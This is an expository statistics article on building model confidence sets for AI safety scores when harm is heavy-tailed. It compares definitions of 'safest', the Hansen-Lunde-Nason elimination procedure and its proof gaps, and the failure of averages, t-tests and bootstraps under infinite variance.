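# Model confidence sets for AI safety scores with heavy tails: when ranks can certify that the safest system is retained

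## Confidence sets of models and the meanings of safest

A model confidence set is a shortlist of competing models, built from test data so that it contains the best model with a stated probability, often 90% or 95%. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) developed the standard version in *The Model Confidence Set* to compare economic forecasts, but they note that the candidates could also be treatments or trading rules. To apply the method to AI systems, an evaluator gives several systems the same prompts, scores the harm in each response, and asks which systems could still be the safest after allowing for chance in the choice of prompts.

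Model confidence sets are usually constructed by comparing average scores. Averages become unreliable when a few prompts produce extremely severe harm, and those are the prompts a safety evaluator most needs to find. Rank comparisons use only the order of the responses from least to most harmful, so one enormous score cannot dominate the result. Whether ranks can replace averages depends heavily on what "safest" means. The word has at least six defensible meanings, which can identify different systems as safest from the same data.

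### The table of severities

The data form a table with one row per prompt and one column per system, where a system is an AI model, alone or with its safeguards. Each cell holds a severity, which is a number for the harm in one response, with higher numbers worse. A toy table with three prompts and three systems might look like this.

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 40 |
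| Prompt 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Prompt 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

*Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference* (Kim and Ramdas, 2025) describes the same layout for language models from different companies, with a loss in each cell. Since all the systems answer the same prompts, an evaluator can subtract one system's severity from another's on each prompt to get the loss difference. For X against Z on prompt 1, it is 1 − 40 = −39. Some prompts raise every system's severity, and the subtraction removes that shared part. If two systems' severities each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the loss difference has variance 2(1 − ρ), which falls from 2 at ρ = 0 to 0.1 at ρ = 0.95. Systems that fail on the same prompts are therefore easier to tell apart than they look from their separate error bars.

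A system's rank is its place among the severities in a row, ordered from lowest to highest. On prompt 1, systems X, Y and Z have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and they would keep those ranks whether Z's severity were 4 or 4 million. These are pooled ranks, taken among all the systems at once, whereas a pairwise comparison uses only two columns. In the toy table, all three systems have an average pooled rank of 2, although Z's mean severity is 15.7 and the means of X and Y are 4 and 4.3.

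Leaderboards use the word differently. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, define a model's true rank as one plus the number of models with a higher true average score. Because these ranks are computed from averages, any problem with the averages affects the ranks too. Neuhof and Benjamini also explain that a row of the score table can stand for a single question, one wording of the questions or a whole subject, and that this choice determines whether a conclusion extends to new questions, new wordings or new subjects. The table is only a sample, so which system is truly safest depends on the population of prompts behind it.

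*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) catalogues the current methods for assigning the numbers in the cells. Many studies ask a language model for a yes-or-no verdict on each response, while others ask for one of five levels or a score from 1 to 10. The most common conventional method searches the response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Safe for Whom?* (2025) separates the severity of a potential harm, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the likelihood that a particular user will suffer it. All these scales put responses in order, but they rarely fix how much worse a 5 is than a 4, which matters for averaging scores but not for ranking them.

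### What a confidence set promises

A model confidence set is like a confidence interval, but for the identity of the best system. A pollster who reports with 95% confidence that between 48% and 54% of voters support a measure has used a procedure whose intervals contain the true share in 95% of repeated polls. A small poll gives a wide interval. The procedure for a model confidence set eliminates some systems, and the remaining systems form the retained set. The safest set consists of the system or systems that are truly best under a stated definition, regardless of what the data show. Coverage is the probability that the retained set contains every system in the safest set.

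Weak data leave many systems in the set. When Hansen and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of American inflation, they could eliminate most candidates in an early period of volatile prices, but a later, calmer period contained much less information for telling the forecasts apart. Requiring more confidence also enlarges the set. *Choosing the Best Volatility Models* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2003), an earlier application to 55 models of stock-market volatility, retained eight models at 75% confidence and 19 at 90% from the same data.

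High coverage alone does not make a procedure useful. An evaluator who retains every system has 100% coverage but learns nothing about which one is safest. A procedure could ignore the scores, keep every system 19 times out of 20 and otherwise keep one at random, and its coverage would still be at least 95%. A useful procedure must guarantee coverage and also retain few systems, at least when the data allow it.

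When several systems tie for best, the guarantee is ambiguous, and Kim and Ramdas distinguish three versions of it. Weak coverage requires that at least one of the tied systems survive with the stated probability. Pointwise coverage requires that each of them survive with that probability, and uniform coverage, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason aim for, requires that they all survive together with that probability. If ten systems tie and each survives with probability 95%, the general bound guarantees only that all ten survive with probability at least 50%. Weak coverage is enough for a buyer who needs one good system, but not for a developer whose equally good system has been dropped.

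Retention is not evidence that a system is safe in absolute terms. If all ten candidates explain on request how to make a nerve agent, the retained set still contains at least one of them, because the procedure never eliminates the last remaining system. A system may also be retained because the evaluator ran too few prompts to expose its failures. An eliminated system appears to be worse than some other candidate by the chosen criterion, but it may still be acceptable. The set gives no information about systems outside the comparison. A 95% set also does not give the probability that a given member is the best, since the 95% describes the procedure over repeated samples.

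A claim about absolute safety needs a fixed limit. For social harms such as bias and misinformation, *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) proposes admitting a model only if its average harm score over the worst 5% of prompts stays within a chosen tolerance. Across the 11 language models scored in the paper, this average ranged from 1.69 to 8.40. A tolerance of 2 would admit one model and a tolerance of 1 would admit none, whereas a model confidence set always retains at least one.

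### Two traditions

Statisticians worked on this problem before the term "model confidence set" existed. In 1954 Bechhofer proposed picking a single best population with a guaranteed probability of being right, provided that the best and second best lie far enough apart. *On a Class of Decision Procedures for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Seal, 1955) suggested choosing a group that should contain the population with the largest mean, and in 1956 Gupta generalized this idea as subset selection. *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* (Gupta and Panchapakesan, 1971) describes the goal as selecting a non-empty subset that includes the best population with probability at least P*, whatever the true parameters are, while keeping the subset small. The simplest rule retains every population whose sample mean lies within a distance d of the highest one, with d large enough to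 meet the guarantee even when all the true means are equal. The early rules mostly assumed independent populations from a known family, such as normal distributions with a common variance. When several populations tied for best, statisticians labelled one of them the best.

Hansen, Lunde and Nason approached the problem through forecasting, in work from 2003 to 2011. Their forecasts were all of the same events, so they could not assume that the columns were independent, and they did not want to assume a particular distribution. They worked with loss differences and eliminated models one at a time until a test detected no difference among those left. The two traditions overlap, since Shimodaira had already used a variant of Gupta's method in 1998 to build what he called a model confidence set.

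### Heavy tails

Both traditions developed around means, which can be sensitive to extreme values. Here, a distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are frequent enough to make its variance, or even its mean, infinite. The standard example is a power law, where the chance that a severity exceeds x falls like x^(−a). A smaller tail exponent a means a heavier tail.

A severity that is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−a) has a heavier tail when a is smaller. With a = 3, one response in a million exceeds 100. With a = 1.5, one in a thousand exceeds 100 and one in a million exceeds 10,000. The mean of a severity that cannot be negative equals the area under its curve of exceedance probabilities, and the area under x^(−a) out to infinity is finite only if a is above 1. The mean of the square involves the area under 2x · x^(−a), so the variance is finite only if a is above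 2. With a = 1.5, the mean is 3 and the variance is infinite.

Any table of scores has a finite average and a finite spread because it has finitely many rows. Only the population can have an infinite average or spread, and in practice this shows up as table averages that jump when one more prompt is added. Scores on a scale that stops at 5 or 10 cannot have a heavy tail in this sense. Some papers use the term more loosely. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), for instance, applies it to scores on a bounded grid whose frequencies fall off more slowly than an exponential curve.

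### Rival definitions of safest

Suppose 1,000 prompts make up the whole population of interest, so there is no sampling error. System A has severity 1 on 999 of them and severity 10,000 on the last. System B has severity 2 on all of them. System A has the lower median severity but System B has the lower mean, so which is safer depends on the measure.

By default, the safest system is the one with the lowest mean severity, which makes sense when severities measure something that adds up, like money lost or people injured. A's mean is (999 + 10,000)/1,000 = 10.999 and B's is 2, so B is safer by this definition. That result depends on a single score, because A would have had the lower mean if the judge had scored its one disaster below 1,001.

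An evaluator can instead compare medians, or a high quantile such as the 99th percentile, the level that 99% of responses do not exceed. A quantile does not measure how bad the responses beyond it are. In the example, A scores better at the median, the 99th percentile and even the 99.9th.

The average over the worst tail was designed to fix this. It is the mean severity over a fixed share of the prompts, such as the worst 5%. In finance it is called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. For A, the mean severity over the worst 50 prompts is (10,000 + 49)/50 = 200.98.

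Many safety evaluations count failures, so the safest system is the one least likely to exceed a harm threshold. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of language models as mental health counsellors, has a model judge rate each conversation from 1 to 5 and counts every severity of 2 or more as a failure. Such a count treats a 2 and a 5 alike, and the ranking can depend on where the threshold is set. A is safer than B if the threshold lies between 1 and 2, but B is safer if it lies between 2 and 10,000.

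Under another definition, the safest system is the one that, compared with each rival, has lower severity on more prompts than it has higher severity. Only discordant prompts, those on which the two systems' severities differ, count, and the size of the difference doesn't matter. By this definition, A beats B by 999 prompts to 1. With three or more systems, there may be no such system. In the toy table, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two prompts out of three.

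The most demanding definition is stochastic dominance, which requires that one system have no greater chance than another of exceeding any severity level. A system that dominates does at least as well by the mean, every quantile and every tail average. But dominance gives only a partial order, because often neither system dominates the other, as with A and B. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, therefore prefer second-order dominance, which for severities means a tail average no higher than the other system's at every size of tail, from the single worst response to the whole distribution. By that standard B dominates A. A's tail average over the worst share p of the prompts is 1 + 9.999/p for any p from 0.001 to 1, so it never drops below 10.999.

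| Definition of safest | System A | System B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 10.999 | 2 | B |
| Median | 1 | 2 | A |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 2 | A |
| Average over the worst 5% | 200.98 | 2 | B |
| Chance of exceeding 1 | 0.1% | 100% | A |
| Chance of exceeding 5 | 0.1% | 0% | B |
| Prompts with the lower severity | 999 | 1 | A |
| Stochastic dominance | no | no | neither |
| Second-order dominance | no | yes | B |

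A procedure that always retains A and eliminates B has 100% coverage if "safest" means the lowest median and zero coverage if it means the lowest mean. A guarantee of 95% coverage is therefore meaningful only if it specifies what "safest" means.

Pairwise majority differs from the other definitions because it depends on which severities are paired on each prompt. Suppose one system scores 10, 20 and 30 on three prompts and another scores 19, 29 and 9. The second system's sorted scores are 9, 19 and 29, each lower than the first's, so it dominates. But the first system has the lower severity on two of the three prompts. Winning on most prompts therefore does not imply a better distribution of harm, nor is it implied by one.

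Which system counts as safest can also depend on the scale of the severity scores. If every severity in the A and B example is replaced by its base-10 logarithm, the mean becomes 0.004 for A and 0.301 for B, so it now favours A. Comparisons by median, pairwise majority or stochastic dominance stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of severities, as do comparisons by threshold if the threshold is rescaled too, but comparisons by mean or tail average can change. Abhishek and colleagues describe their harm scores as meaningful only in their order, and then average them, once on a scale from 0 to 1 and once after a logarithmic transformation. Over the worst 5% of prompts, Qwen3-235B is slightly safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 0-to-1 scale (0.967 against 0.971) but slightly less safe on the logarithmic one (3.895 against 3.868).

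The A and B example shows that the definitions can disagree, but it is less clear how often they do on real systems. In the same study, on 901 shared prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher average over the worst 5% (3.782 against 3.499). Those gaps are small, and resampling the prompts leaves some neighbouring models indistinguishable. Every other pair among the 11 models keeps its order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, so the choice between mean and tail average hardly affected the ranking. Nitsure and colleagues found a bigger discrepancy when they scored language models on 5,000 instructions with a blend of eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats its rivals, but close to last under all the other orderings they tried. Their metrics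 covered general response quality, though, and harm may behave differently.

Changing the target can change how many models a confidence set retains. Hansen and colleagues retained about a third of the 55 volatility models when they used squared forecast errors, which weight large misses heavily, but exactly one when they used absolute errors. Both criteria are averages, which their theory requires because it ranks candidates by expected loss. The chance of exceeding a harm threshold also fits the theory because it is an average of zeros and ones, but a median or a majority of pairwise wins does not fit.

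## What Hansen, Lunde and Nason proved

Hansen and colleagues proved two coverage theorems for a procedure that starts with every system and eliminates them one at a time. Averages enter only through the definition of the safest set and the tests they recommend, so an evaluator could in principle keep the procedure and change the tests. But the theorems have a gap, because their conditions concern fixed sets of systems, while the sets that arise during elimination depend on the data.

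### Eliminating one system at a time

The procedure combines an equivalence test with an elimination rule. The test checks whether all the systems in the current set could have the same expected severity, and the rule picks the system to drop if the test rejects that hypothesis. The steps are:

1. Start with all the systems.
2. Test the hypothesis of equal expected severity for the current set at level α, for example 5%.
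3. If the test rejects, eliminate the system that the rule picks and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and report the current set as the retained set.

Every round uses the same α. Repeated testing at 5% normally makes the chance of at least one false rejection much higher than 5%, but this procedure stops at the first acceptance. If ten systems tie exactly, the procedure can eliminate one only if its first test rejects, which happens with probability 5%. It may then eliminate others, but coverage has already failed by then.

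### The test statistics

For two systems i and j, let D(i, j) be the average loss difference over all the prompts (i's severity minus j's) and let SE(i, j) be the standard error of that average. The pairwise t-statistic is

t(i, j) = D(i, j) / SE(i, j).

An evaluator can also compare a system with the whole current set. Let D(i) be system i's average severity minus the mean of all the averages in the set. Dividing by its standard error gives

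t(i) = D(i) / SE(i).

Hansen and colleagues turn each kind of t-statistic into a test with a matching elimination rule.

| Statistic | Value | System to eliminate |
|---|---|---|
| T-R (range) | largest absolute value of t(i, j) over all pairs | the system with the largest t(i, j) against any rival |
| T-max | largest t(i) over all systems | the system with the largest t(i) |

In the toy table of three prompts, Z's average severity exceeds X's by 11.67 with a standard error of 13.68, so t(Z, X) is 0.85. No other pair has a larger value, so T-R is 0.85 and Z is the candidate for elimination. T-max is also 0.85, with Z again the candidate.

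The largest of many t-statistics is often large by chance, so the critical value must rise with the number of systems. If the systems' scores are independent with equal variances and there are many prompts, the 5% critical value of T-R is about 1.96 for two systems, 2.34 for three and 3.16 for ten. But scores from systems that answer the same prompts are rarely independent, and the right critical value depends on all the correlations between them.

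Hansen and colleagues avoid estimating those correlations one by one by using a block bootstrap, which creates artificial tables from the real one. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010), in the paper's *Appendix*, give the details. The evaluator picks a random row, copies it together with the next few rows, and repeats this until the artificial table is as long as the original. Each copied row contains the scores of all the systems, which preserves the correlations between systems, and copying in blocks preserves dependence between neighbouring rows. From each system's average in the artificial table, the evaluator then subtracts its average in the real one. This makes the systems tie by construction, so the variation that remains is chance. The p-value is the share of artificial tables whose test statistic is at least as large as the real one. (The appendix prints this inequality the wrong way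 round, which would give the strongest evidence the largest p-value. The main paper has it right in its formula for regression models.)

Block length can change the result. The appendix recommends trying several lengths, and its inflation tables give results for blocks of 6, 9 and 12 observations. Most of the p-values barely change, but those of two forecasts fall from 0.109 at the shortest length to 0.100 at the longest, which removes them from the 90% set. If users don't choose a block length, software chooses one for them. *The Model Confidence Set package for R* (Bernardi and Catania, 2014) sets it from autoregressive models of the loss differences and draws 5,000 resamples. The Python library arch defaults to T-R with 1,000 resamples and a block length equal to the square root of the number of rows, which would be 30 for 900 prompts. Its documentation advises users to choose a length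 that suits their data instead.

### The two coverage theorems

Theorem 1 concerns the limit as the number of prompts grows, and it rests on three assumptions. The first is that when all the systems in a set are equally safe, the test rejects with a limiting probability of at most α. The other two are that when the systems are not equally safe, the test rejects with probability approaching 1, and the probability that the rule picks one of the safest systems for removal approaches 0. Under these assumptions, the retained set contains all of the safest systems with limiting probability at least 1 − α, and the probability of retaining any given inferior system approaches 0.

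The proof follows the order of elimination. With enough prompts, the procedure eliminates every inferior system before any of the safest ones. It then tests the set of safest systems, and this test rejects with probability at most α. Later tests take place only after this false rejection, so they do not raise the probability of wrongly eliminating a safest system. If a single system is safest, no test remains once the others are eliminated, and the retained set contains only that system with probability approaching 1.

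Theorem 2 applies to a fixed number of prompts. If the probability that the test rejects and the rule then picks a safest system to eliminate is at most α, coverage is at least 1 − α. In the proof, Hansen and colleagues consider only the first elimination of a safest system, because later eliminations cannot make the failure worse.

An ordinary test limits false rejections when all the systems tie, but this does not guarantee the condition in Theorem 2. If a set contains both safe and inferior systems, the test could reject correctly because one system is terrible, while the rule eliminates a different one. Hansen and colleagues compare this to a murder case, in which it is easier to establish that there was a murder than to identify the murderer.

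They therefore require coherency between test and rule, meaning that the probability of rejecting and then eliminating a safest system must be no higher than the probability that the test would reject if all the systems tied. T-R meets this requirement because a safest system has an expected loss difference of zero or less against every rival, so its t-statistics tend to be no higher than in a tie. The rule eliminates it only if one of those t-statistics is the largest in the set and exceeds the critical value. This is no more likely than some system's t-statistic exceeding the critical value when all the systems tie. The same argument works for T-max.

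*Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014) reports that a programming error broke the original paper's own rule by combining the elimination rule for T-max with a test based on the smallest t(i). A very low t(i) is evidence that some system is better than average, but it does not show that the system with the highest t(i) is inferior. The error affected the published inflation results and one of the two simulation studies, but not the theorems. In the corrected results, T-max produced relatively large sets and T-R produced smaller ones with proper coverage, and the corrigendum now recommends T-R.

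### Reading the p-values

A single run of the procedure gives the retained set at every confidence level. Hansen and colleagues continue the eliminations to the end regardless of the test results, record the p-value of each test, and give each system the largest p-value up to its elimination. A system belongs to the retained set at level α exactly when this running maximum is at least α. Their worked example begins with these eight eliminations.

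| Order of elimination | p-value of the test | Running maximum | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | eliminated | eliminated |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | eliminated | eliminated |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | eliminated | eliminated |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | eliminated | eliminated |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | retained | eliminated |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.07 | retained | eliminated |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.11 | retained | retained |
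| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | retained | retained |

At the 5% level the procedure eliminates four systems and stops at the fifth test, whose p-value is 0.07. The sixth test has a p-value of 0.04, but the procedure stops before reaching it, and the running maximum accounts for this by staying at 0.07. At the 10% level the procedure eliminates six systems. At 2.5% it eliminates only one, because the second test has a p-value of 0.04.

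The last surviving system gets a p-value of 1 by convention because it is trivially as good as itself, so this value does not mean the system is certain to be the safest.

### Where averages enter

Hansen and colleagues define the safest set as the systems whose expected loss is no higher than any other system's. This set always has at least one member, because a finite list of expected losses has a minimum. The t-statistics use sample averages to estimate the differences in expected loss, and the bootstrap relies on those averages being approximately normal.

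The paper's Assumption 2 gives the conditions for this approximation. The loss differences must be stationary, meaning that their joint distribution does not change from one part of the table to another. The loss difference between every pair of systems must vary, which rules out entering the same deterministic system twice. Rows must become less dependent on each other as they get farther apart. The loss differences must also have a finite moment of some order above 2, which for a power law means a tail exponent above 2.

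Dependence between rows k apart must fade at a rate of about k^(−r/(r−2)). This is k^(−2) when r = 4 but k^(−21) when r = 2.1, so heavier tails (smaller r) leave less room for dependence between prompts. Prompts drawn independently from a fixed population meet the dependence condition for any r.

All these conditions apply to the loss differences, not to the severities themselves, so extreme harm that all the systems share equally cancels out. It does not cancel out when one system fails catastrophically on a prompt that its rivals handle well. Bounded scores always meet the moment condition. If severity is uncapped and has a tail exponent of 1.5, Assumption 2 can fail even though the safest set is well defined.

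Finance researchers use model confidence sets to study extreme losses by building the tail into the loss function. In *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models*, Sasaki and Omori (2026) apply the procedure to models that forecast two measures of risk for IBM's share price. These are value-at-risk, which is a low quantile of the daily return, and expected shortfall, which is the average return below that quantile. They score each day's pair of forecasts with a loss function whose expected value is lowest when both forecasts are correct. At the 1% level, a return below the forecast quantile adds 100 times the gap between the two, divided by the size of the forecast shortfall. An average of such losses can rank forecasts of tail risk, but it cannot directly rank AI systems by their tail harm. No fixed score for each response can do that, because whether a response belongs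 to a system's worst 1% depends on that system's other responses.

The elimination procedure itself is more flexible, because the logic of Theorems 1 and 2 doesn't require "safest" to mean the lowest expected severity or the test to use a t-statistic. An evaluator could define the safest set by medians or pairwise wins and use a matching test, such as a rank test. But the new definition needs to be checked, because it can leave the safest set empty. For example, the three systems in the toy table beat one another in a cycle, so none is safest by pairwise majority. Every retained set contains the empty set, so coverage would be 100% and the guarantee would be meaningless.

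### When the data choose the sets

Replacing the test also requires a closer look at the proofs. Kim and Ramdas describe a "subtle, yet fundamental" gap in them, which they credit Johanna Ziegel with pointing out. Hansen and colleagues state their assumptions for each fixed set of systems, but their procedure uses the results of earlier comparisons to select a set, then tests that set on the same data. A 5% error rate that holds for a set chosen in advance may not hold for one selected using the data.

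Suppose system A is the safest of 21 and the other 20 are equally bad. An artificial procedure eliminates those 20 in random order until A faces the last one, and then eliminates A. For any pair fixed in advance, say A and B, the test eliminates A only if B comes last, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%. For larger sets the probability of eliminating A is zero. Every fixed set therefore satisfies the condition in Theorem 2 at the 5% level, yet the procedure eliminates A every time, so its coverage is zero. No one would use such a test, and T-R does not behave like this. But the example shows that Theorem 2 is false if its condition covers only fixed sets, though it is true if the condition covers the sets that the procedure actually reaches, which is much harder to verify.

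Kim and Ramdas conclude that the proofs need stronger assumptions, and they doubt whether those would hold in practice. But a short argument repairs the proof of Theorem 1 as long as the list of systems and the population of prompts stay the same. With one safest system and 20 inferior ones, there are 1,048,575 sets that contain the safest system and at least one other. As the number of prompts grows, the chance of wrongly eliminating the safest system from any one of these sets goes to zero, so the sum of the chances does too. The only other set that matters contains just the safest system, and it is fixed. Theorem 1 therefore holds in the limit, but it gives no assurance for 500 prompts, or for systems too close together for 500 prompts to separate.

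Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The Sequential Rejection Principle of Familywise Error Control*, provide a more general repair. Applied to this problem, their principle calls for a statistic for each system that stays the same throughout the procedure. The evaluator eliminates any system whose statistic reaches the critical value for the current set. Two conditions then guarantee coverage:

- The critical value for a larger set is never lower than the critical value for a smaller set inside it.
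- If the current set were exactly the safest set, the chance of eliminating any of its members would be at most α.

In at least a share 1 − α of samples, no safest system reaches the critical value for the safest set. In these samples, as long as the procedure has not eliminated a safest system, the current set contains the whole safest set, so its critical value is at least as high. The safest systems' statistics have not changed, so none of them can reach the current set's critical value. The error bound therefore has to hold for only one fixed set, whatever route the procedure takes. Goeman and Solari also show by a counterexample that this ordering of critical values must hold even between sets that could never occur in the same run, not just along the route actually taken.

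The statistics of Hansen and colleagues change when a system is eliminated. In the toy table, Y's average severity is 3.67 below the mean of the set while Z is present, but 0.17 above it after Z is eliminated. In T-R, a system's largest t-statistic can fall when the system it compares worst against is eliminated. One way to meet the conditions is to compare each remaining system with all the others in the original set, including the eliminated ones, and use the largest of those t-statistics. If the evaluator reuses the same bootstrap tables in every round, as the appendix already requires, the critical values cannot fall as the set grows, because adding systems cannot lower the maximum in each table. The system with the lowest average severity is never eliminated, since none of its t-statistics is positive. However, this method uses a higher critical value than the current set alone would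 need, and the bootstrap is still an approximation that relies on averages.

Kim and Ramdas test each system separately instead of using a sequence of sets. They use half the prompts to find the system's strongest-looking rival and the other half to test whether the system is worse than that rival. Testing each system at level α gives pointwise coverage, but uniform coverage can be lower. For example, suppose two systems tie for safest and a procedure drops each of them in a different 5% of samples. Its pointwise coverage is 95%, its uniform coverage is 90%, and its weak coverage is 100% because it always keeps at least one of the two.

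To get uniform coverage, Kim and Ramdas divide α by the number of systems, so with α = 5% and 20 systems, each test uses a level of 0.25%. Hansen and colleagues had considered a similar correction and rejected it because it makes inferior systems harder to eliminate. To reduce this correction, Kim and Ramdas first screen out clearly inferior systems and then divide α only by the number that remain. If four of the 20 remain, the final tests use a level of 1.25%. Both versions still require conditions on the tails. The basic test requires slightly more than a finite variance for the loss differences, and the theorem for the two-stage version requires a bounded standardized third moment.

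All these guarantees are approximate for a finite number of prompts. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, obtain an exact one when the loss differences have a known bound. For each pair of systems, they imagine a bet that system i is worse than system j. The bettor starts with 1 unit and, after each prompt, multiplies it by 1 + λd, where d is i's loss minus j's and λ controls the size of the bet. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, d lies between −4 and 4 and their method allows λ up to 1/8, so the multiplier lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the prompts are independent draws and i is no worse than j, the bettor cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Arnold and colleagues average the bettor's totals over all of i's rivals, adjust for the number of systems, and eliminate i if the result reaches 20.

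Their guarantee holds at every sample size simultaneously, so an evaluator can keep adding prompts and checking the results, which the original procedure does not allow. It also covers some unbounded loss differences, provided their tails decay at least exponentially, which power-law tails do not.

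## Why averages fail when harm is heavy-tailed

Comparisons of average harm can fail for three reasons, only one of which requires infinite variance. First, the sample may not contain the prompts that determine the mean. Second, even if it does, the usual formulas for chance error may be wrong. Third, no formula gives a useful test that is valid for every population with a finite mean.

### Disasters missing from the sample

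In a rarer and more severe version of the earlier example, system A has severity 100,000 on one prompt in 10,000 and severity 1 on the rest, while system B still has severity 2 on every prompt. The rare prompt raises A's mean severity by 10, to about 11, so B is safer on average. But a random sample of 1,000 prompts misses the rare one with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. In those evaluations A's severity is exactly 1 lower than B's on every prompt, and the evidence against B looks overwhelming. A procedure that compares averages therefore eliminates B, the safer system, about nine times in ten.

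If one of the 1,000 prompts triggers the disaster, A's average rises to 101, about nine times its true value. Its standard error rises to 100 because it depends on the same single score. The t-statistic for A against B is then only 0.99, so the evaluator retains both systems. Four disasters would push the t-statistic past 1.96, but the chance of four or more in 1,000 prompts is about four in a million. Even a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster requires about 30,000 prompts.

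No severity here exceeds 100,000, so the variance is finite and the theory of Hansen and colleagues applies in the limit, but only very large samples come close to that limit. Ranks cannot recover a prompt missing from the sample either, and they favour A even when the sample contains that prompt.

### Infinite variance

With a finite variance, the error of an average over n prompts shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. For a tail exponent a between 1 and 2, *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case* (Romano and Wolf, 1999) gives the slower rate n^(1/a − 1).

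The largest severity determines how quickly the error in the average shrinks. Among n prompts, it is typically about n^(1/a), and it moves the average by that amount divided by n. With a = 1.5, the largest of 1,000 severities is around 100 and moves the average by 0.1, while the largest of a million is around 10,000 and still moves it by 0.01. Using a thousand times as many prompts therefore reduces the error by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 if the variance were finite. At a = 1.5, the error is proportional to the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many prompts. Halving it takes 64 times as many at a = 1.2 and 2,048 times as many at a = 1.1.

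The t-statistic still has a limiting distribution, but it is not normal. The limit depends on the tail exponent and the balance between the two tails, so 1.96 is no longer the right critical value. Romano and Wolf simulated samples of 100 observations and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true mean.

| Tail exponent | Power law with one tail | Symmetric stable distribution |
|---|---|---|
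| 1.9 | 80% | 94% |
| 1.7 | 75% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 52% | 98% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 98% |

Stable distributions are the limiting shapes for sums of heavy-tailed quantities. The usual interval performs badly when the extremes all lie on one side, but surprisingly well when they are balanced between both sides.

Statisticians often turn to the bootstrap when a formula fails, and Hansen and colleagues use it for their critical values. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap can fail too. As the sample grows, the distribution of the bootstrapped averages approaches a random limit that depends on which sample the evaluator drew, rather than the correct distribution.

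In the table with one disaster, the disaster's row is missing from about 37% of the artificial 1,000-row tables, appears once in about 37% and appears twice in about 18%. A's bootstrapped averages therefore cluster near 1, 101 and 201. These clusters reflect how often the bootstrap copied one row, which has little to do with how disasters vary between evaluations. The problem fades under finite variance once the sample contains many disasters of similar size, but it persists under infinite variance because larger samples keep turning up larger disasters. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that when the bootstrap distribution fails to converge, a small number of extreme values determine its behaviour.

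Bootstrapping a mean works when the variance is finite and usually fails when it is infinite. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that the variance must be finite for the bootstrap to work with probability 1 as the sample grows. Under a weaker form of convergence, the bootstrap also works for infinite-variance populations whose averages still become normal, such as a power law with tail exponent exactly 2.

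A tail exponent slightly above 2 also causes problems. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, shows that for exponents between 2 and 3 the t-test's error rate approaches its nominal level slowly, and that the bootstrap does not speed this up. At an exponent of 2.5, the gap between the actual and nominal error rates shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4), so halving it requires at least 16 times as many prompts.

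### When shared tails cancel

Only the tails of the loss differences matter here, so extreme harm that two systems share equally does not affect the comparison of their averages. Suppose the danger inherent in a prompt, C, has a tail exponent of 1.5. If one system has severity C + 1 and another has severity C + 2, their losses always differ by 1, however dangerous the prompt.

The cancellation depends on the danger adding the same amount to both severities. If the severities are C and 1.1C, they rise and fall together perfectly, but the loss difference is 0.1C. That difference exceeds a given high level about one thirty-second as often as C does, yet it still has a tail exponent of 1.5 and infinite variance. High correlation between systems therefore does not guarantee that the tails cancel.

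When one system refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, the loss difference has the full heavy tail of the complying system's loss, all on one side. If both systems fail but on unrelated prompts, the loss difference has two heavy tails, and the heavier one determines its exponent. These tails balance when the systems fail equally often and equally badly, much as in the symmetric column of the table. The usual interval may therefore work tolerably for two systems with similar failures but go badly wrong in the comparison a safety evaluator usually cares about, between a well-guarded system and one with rare catastrophes.

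### The impossibility theorem

A better test might seem to be the answer. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no test of a mean can be both valid and useful over all distributions with finite means. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out the argument. The theorem covers any collection of distributions that meets these conditions:

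- Every distribution in the collection has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the collection.
- A mixture of any two distributions in the collection also belongs to it.

The theorem applies to any bounded quantity computed from the sample. Over all the distributions in the collection with mean m, the quantity's expected value has the same upper and lower limits for every m. A test's decision is such a quantity, with 1 for rejection and 0 for acceptance. So if a test rejects at most 5% of the time whenever the true mean is zero, it rejects at most 5% of the time whatever the true mean is. It is therefore no better at detecting a nonzero mean than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

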